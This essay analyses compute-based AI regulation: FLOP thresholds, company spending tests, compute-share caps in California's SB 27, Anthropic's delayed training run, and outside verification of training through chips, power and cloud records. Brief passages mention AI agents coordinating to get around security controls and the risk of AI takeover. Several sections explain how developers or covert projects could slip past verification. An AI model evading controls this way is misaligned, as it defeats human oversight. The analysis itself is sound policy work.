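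OpenAI's o1 was far better than GPT-4o at science and mathematics, but its RL probably added less than 10% to the training FLOP that a law would count for GPT-4o. A regulator comparing only the two totals would have had no reason to look at o1 more closely.

Regulators could give RL a higher weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, because the value of RL depends on the base model, the tasks and the quality of the scoring, and changes as developers use more of it. Epoch AI and its co-authors think this makes the problem worse than ordinary efficiency gains do. Lawmakers could account for more efficient pretraining by lowering the threshold every few years, but new kinds of training change what the compute total means.

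After training, a model's abilities depend on the tools around it and how long it can run. The essay cites Claude Code, a product that gives Claude outside tools and makes it a much better programmer without more training. The Hugging Face attack also fits this objection. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls, and training compute doesn't measure the number of agents.

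Toby Ord makes a related argument in the Forethought essay on inference scaling. Thresholds work best if training largely determines what a model can do. But a finished model can also get better results by using more compute on each task, so a model below the threshold with a large inference budget may do things that used to require a model above it. An assessment made at the end of training can be out of date as soon as somebody runs the model on a larger budget. Lawmakers could try to add inference compute to the total, but the amount varies from user to user, and no one knows it when training ends.

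Ord also considers inference that developers use to train the next model. The EU's rule covers this better than California's because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

A developer could deliberately stay below a threshold by moving work into categories or models that a law does not count. It would often have commercial reasons to make the same choices, since distilled models are cheaper to serve and, in 2025, RL gave better returns than more pretraining. A regulator would therefore struggle to prove that a developer was trying to avoid the law, and the threshold can lose much of its effect even if nobody intends it.

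### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They want to use it to choose which models to evaluate, and then judge the danger from the evaluations. A law therefore needs a criterion that can be applied before the evaluations are run. At that point a developer knows roughly how much compute the training takes, but not the model's benchmark scores or how many users it will have.

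*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, reached a similar view. It found training compute the most attractive measure among those based on the cost of a model, but recommended that lawmakers combine it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53 follows this reasoning by requiring the state, in its yearly advice, to consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

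Compute does well on the first of these criteria if a developer trains a model once, but less well if training continues, since the developer may not have decided in advance how many rounds of RL to do. The EU deals with this by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Adding synthetic data and other items to the count makes it more complete but also less simple, and simplicity is one of the main reasons for using compute.

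Compute thresholds also exempt small developers. Reflection pretrained Beam with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even if RL doubled that, the model would stay below every current threshold. Most university researchers and start-ups use far less. If lawmakers instead required capability tests for all models, thousands of developers with nothing to report would have to run them.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a threshold includes a harmless model, a company that could afford a very expensive training run has to do some extra testing and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the model may be released without proper testing. This favours a fairly low threshold for companies that can afford to comply, along with a power to designate models below it. The EU has both, while the American states have a high threshold and no designation power, which is a weak combination now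 that developers can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI and its co-authors also defend thresholds by arguing that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the top of the range of compute spending. This is truer of companies than of individual models, as R1 and the 2026 Claude models show.

### How many models the thresholds would include

A filter is useful only if it selects a manageable number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected total training compute for each year and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. From this, they estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). They also expected the number of models added each year to keep rising.

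The forecast for 10²⁶ looks high so far. Outsiders can name only about five such models with some confidence, from Grok 3 to Fable. The true number is higher, because Google and others do not publish their totals. But the count would have to triple in each of the next two years to reach even 45 by the end of 2028 if it is five now, or more than double each year if it is ten.

Developers' choices probably explain much of the shortfall. A forecast that assumes developers will divide growing compute among models as before will be too high if they put the extra chips into experiments, or if they find that RL on a smaller base model gives better results. Anthropic, for example, could have done many more runs of 10²⁶ FLOP than it seems to have done.

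The comparison also depends on what counts as a model. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are separate releases, and under a cumulative rule each one's total includes the compute from the training it inherited. If every update counts as a model, the number of models above the threshold could rise quickly even with few new pretraining runs. A regulator would then receive several sets of documents about closely related models.

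The forecast of 103 models above 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to believe. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and reaching the forecast would take about 21 more a year, which does not seem like many when such a run costs about $16 million. Anthropic's proposal would therefore apply to many more models than California's present rule, though the size condition would limit how many companies it covers.

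Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If Grok 3 is the largest run, Epoch AI's figure for it puts the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP now, and the example model would just exceed it in California. If Anthropic's next pretraining run reaches the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov guesses, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The developer of a similar model trained a few months later would then have no duties for it, only because a competitor had trained a larger one.

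Whether that is a flaw depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold annual gain that Barnett cites, a developer in late 2026 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The American threshold has stayed at 10²⁶, so a model can now be considerably more capable than in 2023 without exceeding it.

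## Rules for companies and for how they divide their compute

A compute threshold for a single model leaves out most of a developer's research compute, and a developer can stay under it by spreading its work over several models. A company-level rule avoids both problems because it depends on the company's size, spending or activity. It can cover experiments, unreleased models and research agents, however little compute any one model took.

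### Revenue and spending tests

California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It defines frontier developers by training compute and places further duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, this figure covers the previous year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act also uses $500 million.

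Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the revenue threshold as a way to spare smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs.

Revenue is also a poor measure of research. A company with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue, and a fast-growing company's revenue last year may be a poor guide to what it is doing now. SB 27, a bill that California legislators introduced in December 2026, would use spending instead. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development (R&D) in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

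On compute alone, OpenAI spent about five times that much on research in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less than $1 billion.

The main argument for a spending test is that companies can't easily avoid it by rearranging the work. Distilling a large model into a small one, restarting RL from an older base or splitting one big run into ten changes the training compute of each model but has little effect on the company's total budget. A developer also usually knows its budget before it knows how long it will keep training a particular model. The rule needs to cover only a few companies. SB 27's author, State Senator Josh Becker, expects his bill to apply to the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

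A company-level rule can miss a small company that builds a capable model. DeepSeek's R1 needed little training compute, and a company that learns from the leaders' results may never need a billion-dollar research budget. Such a rule can also burden a large company for harmless work, such as improving its translation software. SB 53 and SB 27 reduce this second problem by applying only to companies that have also trained a large model, but this brings back some weaknesses of compute thresholds.

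How serious these objections are depends on what the rule is for. If lawmakers want to stop people from misusing a particular model, the size of its developer hardly matters, and they need a rule that applies to models. If they want to slow down AI research, a few companies with very large budgets matter most, and a small company a year behind them is less of a problem. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make.

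### Publishing each model's training compute

The simplest rule would require developers to publish how much compute they used to train each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on companies to do this voluntarily and argues that they could do it within a day because they already need the figures for regulators. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and Our World in Data, where Ritchie works, has no estimate for half of the models it would like to include, most of which are at the frontier.

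Ritchie wants the figures because they would help show what is driving AI progress. If progress comes mostly from larger training runs, chip factories, data centres and electricity grids limit how fast AI can improve. If it comes mostly from better methods, progress could be much faster.

Even partial disclosure can be useful. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's models led Nesov to revise his estimates sharply. But the published figures would not be enough to answer Ritchie's question fully, because developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Two companies could report the same training compute for their models while one used ten times as much compute on research as the other.

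Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, doubts that the figures would be comparable, because companies can count FLOP in different ways. This is a problem, as the hypothetical model family showed, but companies could largely solve it by publishing each item separately. That would take more work than publishing one number, but far less than accounting for all of a company's compute.

### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

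Dean and Larsen propose that developers do account for all of it, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it took and who ran it. For research, the log includes the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it records whether the results feed into training.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job as capabilities research or something else. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
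3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of the projects that it did not count as capabilities research, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The published shares could then support an agreement or a law that limits capabilities research. Dean and Larsen give the hypothetical example of a developer that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%.

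| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% and 20% figures combine the first two rows. Customer use counts towards capabilities if the company trains on the resulting data, because otherwise a developer could generate training data through its own product and report the compute as serving customers.

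The developer in the example gives up 70% of its capabilities compute but does not have to switch off any chips. Most of that compute goes to customers instead, which makes the cut much cheaper than a pause. If research labour stayed the same, methods would improve about 58% as fast as before, according to the labour-and-compute formula. The slowdown would probably be larger, because AI agents now do some of that labour and their compute is also limited.

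However, a limit on the share does not permanently limit the amount of capabilities compute. If the developer's total compute quadruples every year, a developer cut from 66% to 20% will regain its original amount after about ten months. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their estimate is plausible, since at fourfold growth a company cut from 66% to 15% would take about 13 months to regain its original amount. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

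### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot give a precise definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work greatly improves capabilities.

This broad definition makes it harder to disguise ordinary research as safety work, but it also discourages some useful safety work. For example, fixing flawed scoring in RL tasks makes a model both safer and more capable, so under a cap it would compete for compute with all other work that improves the model. But with a narrower definition, a developer could describe much of its RL as fixing tasks.

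An auditor also cannot always tell what a project will be useful for. A model trained to spot dishonest work by agents is a safety tool, but a developer could later use it to score another model's attempts during RL training. Recording how each job's results feed into other jobs would help, though the auditor might have to reclassify compute months after the developer reported it.

The random sample should catch large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute labelled as outside capabilities research belongs inside it, a sample of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% does, the chance is 45%. But the company writes the project descriptions, and the sample helps only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

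Dean and Larsen think that a developer determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reports 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it claims. The error would also exceed the compute used for all the safety work Anthropic reported for one week in July, which was about 6% of its research compute alone.

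The 6% is a design target that nobody has tested at a real company, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal. They are especially worried about mislabelled research and research run on compute that the company doesn't log, both of which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Finding unlogged compute would require checks that do not rely on the company's own records.

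Still, a published share of compute is at least specific enough to debate, which answers a common complaint about proposals for "pacing" AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that pacing has become popular although nobody knows what it would mean in practice, and that many of the suggested mechanisms are flawed.

### California's two bills

California legislators introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, and AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. The legislature has not yet considered either bill, and much of their content could change. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor both.

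AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, it would place evaluators inside companies, toughen enforcement, lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The state would assign the evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Newsweek, and developers would have to assess severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. AB 1 would therefore cover unreleased models much better than SB 53, but it would not limit how much compute a company uses for research.

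SB 27 would. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the most detailed account. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, though they also criticise it at length. It has two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027:

- A cap on the share of compute that a company uses for frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
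- A waiting period after a company last changes a model's parameters. During this time, it could train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI R&D.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act does not yet give figures for its cap or waiting period. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

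The waiting period suits models that developers keep training, because every update restarts it. If the period were 60 days, a company could freeze a copy of its model and use it for research once the 60 days had passed, but its researchers would always be using a version at least that old.

Becker argues that competition pushes companies to put constant acceleration ahead of safety checks. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, said companies are unwilling to risk falling behind. This competitive pressure is the main reason to make a cap mandatory. A company that moved most of its research chips to serving customers on its own would fall behind its competitors, but a cap on all companies would change their relative positions much less.

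### Objections to SB 27

The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the biggest weakness Lifland and colleagues find. A company could do its research with smaller models instead. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a new model below the threshold could match the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows, and distillation could produce an even better one. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

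The exemption could matter even more for experiments. Most experiments that developers run before a large training run use thousands of times less than 10²⁵ FLOP each. If the final law counted only work on models above the threshold, it would miss much of the experimental compute that justifies a cap on R&D. Whether these experiments count also affects which companies the law covers, since the $1 billion must also be spent on R&D for models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

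The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research and half for customers, and counts the operations they actually perform. If the research chips reach 10% of their peak speed and the customer chips reach 20%, research accounts for only a third of the operations. A company with several kinds of chip could also assign them to make its research share look as small as possible. Counting chip-hours in a common unit, as Dean and Larsen propose, would be harder to manipulate because an idle or inefficiently used chip would count in full.

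A cap on the share also favours companies with many customers. A laboratory that uses 100,000 chips for research and 50,000 for customers would need 500,000 chips in total to keep all its research under a 20% cap. An established company might already have that many. According to Mowshowitz, Roon, a well-known AI commentator, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional compute caps. The advantage to established companies may be one reason to share that concern. An absolute cap would treat the two companies equally, but the state would have to keep raising it or accept that research compute could not grow.

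Enforcement would start slowly. White and others report that independent evaluators would verify the companies' monthly reports, but Lifland and colleagues note that this verification becomes compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Anthropic has recently spent about $10 billion a quarter on compute, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes, so the percentage will largely determine whether the penalty matters.

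Start-ups could also use a large developer's models for AI research without a waiting period, and this research would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would then reach the developer. This is a more serious version of the small-company objection, because the large developer would have a reason to encourage the start-ups' research.

Others object that slowing American companies at all could let China catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States' main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a research lead of a few months. If so, moving compute from research to customers would preserve most of that advantage. But the United States could still lose its research lead, and Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work.

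Reducing risk may not require cutting capabilities research. Gan models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. In the baseline case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the developer goes at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

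This favours SB 27's minimum share for safety over its cap. However, the regulator in Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the model excludes the long delays that supporters of a cap want. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also too high for us to be satisfied with the minimum share.

Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could gain about a year if things go very well, but that it may still do too little and come too late. Each of them gives a median forecast of 2027 for when AI will be able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz endorses both bills for a similar reason. He says he would not have supported anything like SB 27 a year earlier because he would have worried more about how the state would implement it.

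### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small test of what happens when a company postpones a large run but continues its other research. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's parameters from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress by January was not good enough (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

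*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Dean, Larsen and Lifland also work, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic has delayed one run and has not stopped its R&D.

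By a rough calculation, starting a training run six weeks late can delay the finished model by only about 19 days. Suppose the run would have taken 13 weeks. If training methods improve threefold a year, the later run needs about 12% less compute for the same result. If Anthropic's computing power also grows fourfold a year, the company will have about 17% more of it when the later run starts. That run then takes just under 10 weeks instead of 13.

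During those 19 days, Anthropic's researchers can still use the company's existing models. If the new model would make research 15% faster, they lose about three days' worth of progress by not having it. The 15% is an assumption, and some of Anthropic's growth in spending comes from higher prices, so this estimate illustrates the reasoning but does not confirm the forecast.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a footnote in which Amodei said that continuing smaller-scale R&D would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He seems to mean the delay to the model, while the AI Futures Project estimated the delay to dangerous capabilities. This distinction helps reconcile his statement with the forecast, because the model can be delayed by several weeks while dangerous capabilities are delayed by only a few days.

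Researchers easily find other uses for their chips, as researchers at OpenAI did when the company restricted work on Astra in August. If the same happens at Anthropic, the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research will hardly change during the delay, and a report of the kind SB 27 requires would show almost no slowdown.

The estimate of two to three days is still a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic says it wants better security and alignment before it trains a more powerful model, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if the rest of its research continues at full speed. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to safety and security, which may slow its research more than delaying the run does.

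Anthropic is also trying a waiting period like SB 27's. It will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least initially. The AI Futures Project expects even the 14-day version to have a larger effect than the six-week delay, if Anthropic keeps it as AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
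|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The delay to one pretraining run happens only once, but the waiting period applies to every new model, and each model helps build the next. The later milestone is therefore delayed by more than the waiting period.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. They say the delays are not longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

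Unlike a waiting period, a cap on research compute would limit research with old models as well as new ones. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research and each new model would otherwise speed up work on the next.

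## Detecting and verifying training from outside a company

A government checking a rival country's AI development has to use what it can observe for itself. The rival's companies might falsify their logs or refuse to show them, so the government cannot rely on log audits like those Dean and Larsen propose. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could control where chips go, or have manufacturers build chips that report their own use.

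### How many chips a run needs

At 35% utilisation, an H100 does about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 180 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time therefore needs about 18,600 H100s, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1,860, though finishing either run sooner would take more.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | H100s for 90 days | H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,860 | 3,700 | 11,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 18,600 | 37,200 | 111,000 |
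| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model) | 279,000 | 557,000 | 1.7 million |

An agreement that monitors only very large clusters would miss many of these runs. President Biden's executive order would have made cloud companies report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic or half as many doing 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 18,600 H100s would have been well below that threshold, yet it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months.

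A developer can also train on fewer chips for longer. With 1,860 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five years. That makes little sense while training methods become three times as efficient each year, because a developer that waited two years could get the same result with a ninth of the compute. If an agreement slowed research everywhere, a long run would be less of a disadvantage.

No limit on cluster size would catch most experiments. Meta's largest test run before pretraining Llama 3 used 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in a little over three days.

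### What outsiders can observe

Chip sales show the world's total AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of it, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, so there are few suppliers to track. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Sales figures are less useful for locating chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The 4 to 8 million sold but not yet running are enough for more than 200 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

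Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph them under construction, and infrared images can reveal their heat. These images show whether a site is big enough for a particular training run, but not whether the run is taking place.

Electricity use gives a second estimate of a site's size. At the ratio of power to computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, chips equivalent to 18,600 H100s would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as 16,000 American homes, and a tenth as many would draw 2 megawatts. Older chips would need more power for the same capacity. But power is an imprecise way to count chips. Even with OpenAI's own power figures, Epoch AI can only estimate that the company probably had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those two numbers is enough chips for 50 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

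A big pretraining run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but so can a climate simulation or hundreds of small experiments run in a row. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control chips. It finds that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

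Cloud companies can see much more because they bill their customers. They know how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. RL could be harder to recognise because most of its chip time can go on inference, the same kind of work as serving a model to users.

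Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approaches a limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, so a warning might come at 20 million. The total would include small jobs, but it would not distinguish a customer running thousands of experiments from one doing a single large run. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share their figures.

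### Reports from the chips themselves

A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to locate advanced chips, to stop smugglers taking them to China. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia's representatives said privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia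 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Location reports would help inspectors find chips but would not show what the chips were doing. Meters that counted each chip's operations would provide more information about that. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun in 2026, they would become common only between about 2032 and 2034.

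| Source of information | Total capacity | One large run | Many small runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Approximately | No | No |
| Satellite and infrared images | Approximately, for each site | Only whether the site is big enough | No |
| Power use | Approximately, for each site | A hint, but other work can look similar | No |
| Cloud companies' records | Yes, for rented chips | Usually, if the customer uses one company | Total chip-hours only |
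| Location reports | Yes, for chips that report | No | No |
| Meters on chips (not yet built) | Yes, and how much of it is in use | Only with data linking the chips to one job | Total FLOP only |

Only cloud records now give outsiders much chance of recognising a large training run. No method in the table can distinguish many small runs from other work, because doing so requires access to the site.

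*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a known cluster does, so that a verifier can check the owner's claims about it. It does not cover undeclared chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, argues that it is probably not enough to check only a model's total training FLOP or the overall split between training and inference. For example, a company could report the inference it uses for RL training as inference for customers.

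*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining both kinds of check in an agreement led by the United States and China, which would limit training FLOP, track chips and verify their use. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China on AI to start preparing verification measures.

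### Who has the chips

Monitoring only the leading AI companies would leave most chips unmonitored. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, more than 8 million were used for other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models. Those chips could carry out over 400 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

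These figures also put an upper bound on how many sites inspectors might have to monitor. The world's 16 million H100-equivalents could have filled at most about 860 sites with 18,600 each. The true number was much smaller, since the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands. For sites with 1,860, the maximum was about 8,600. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, the maximums will rise to about 2,600 and 26,000. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore give inspectors up to ten times as many sites to monitor.

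There are far fewer companies to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* estimates that around a dozen companies have data centres that could support frontier training.

Inspectors would need to know who rents each site as well as who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 11 days. A satellite image would not have shown the change of tenant.

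OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's compute. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. But the total would by then be 243 times as large, so the remaining 20% would be about 60 times as much compute as everyone else has today.

### Training spread across several sites

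Sending a trillion parameters over a 100-gigabit connection takes about 80 seconds. If several sites had to exchange an update of that size after every 10-second step of pretraining, their chips would be idle almost 90% of the time.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites merge their copies only after many steps. With 100 steps between merges, the same chips would wait only about 7% of the time. But the copies diverge before each merge, which makes the training less efficient.

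In 2025 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about this kind of training were overstated, because governments could still track the few companies that buy enough chips, and because the fibre-optic cables needed to connect large sites are hard to lay in secret. Some companies were already training across several of their own data centres. Google had done so for its first Gemini model, and Microsoft had reportedly signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion.

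The largest DiLoCo-trained model that Transformer mentioned had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a later model trained by a similar method, has 72 billion, but its developers combined only about 20 copies, and a frontier run might need thousands. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised run by July 2026 had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it still used specialised AI chips. If frontier scale means Grok 3's training compute, 0.1% is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which fewer than 100 H100s in one room could do in 180 days.

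Heim and Pilz's view of frontier pretraining has held up so far. Decentralised training is a bigger threat to an agreement with a low compute limit, because 10²⁵ FLOP is only about 20 times the compute used in that decentralised run.

RL is much easier to spread across sites because most of them send back only text and scores. Ten thousand attempts of 30,000 tokens each come to about 1.2 gigabytes, which the same connection could carry in a tenth of a second. Each site also needs only enough chips to hold a copy of the model, so it can be far smaller than a pretraining cluster.

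However, RL needs more chips for the same FLOP because its utilisation is low. At 9% utilisation, the figure in the earlier example, 10²⁵ FLOP of RL in 180 days would take about 7,200 H100s instead of 1,860. As developers do more RL, the size of individual clusters will become less informative, but anyone training a large model will still need many chips in total.

### Whether small final runs help covert projects

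When McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. His main example was Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which countries would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a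 decade to gain a decisive advantage.

If 1.5% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were used for training, that would be 240,000. In 180 days, these could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 13 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A covert project could also skip many experiments, because the research would be public. The table shows how many chips such a project would need for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, depending on how much other research it had to do. It assumes that shares of spending are also shares of chip time.

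| Final run's share of research compute | H100s needed | Share of the world's running chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies everything) | 18,600 | 0.1% |
| 22.6% (as at MiniMax) | 82,000 | 0.5% |
| 9.6% (as at OpenAI in 2024) | 190,000 | 1.2% |

All three projects would fit within the missing 1.5%. To rule out even the smallest, inspectors would have to find 99.9% of the chips.

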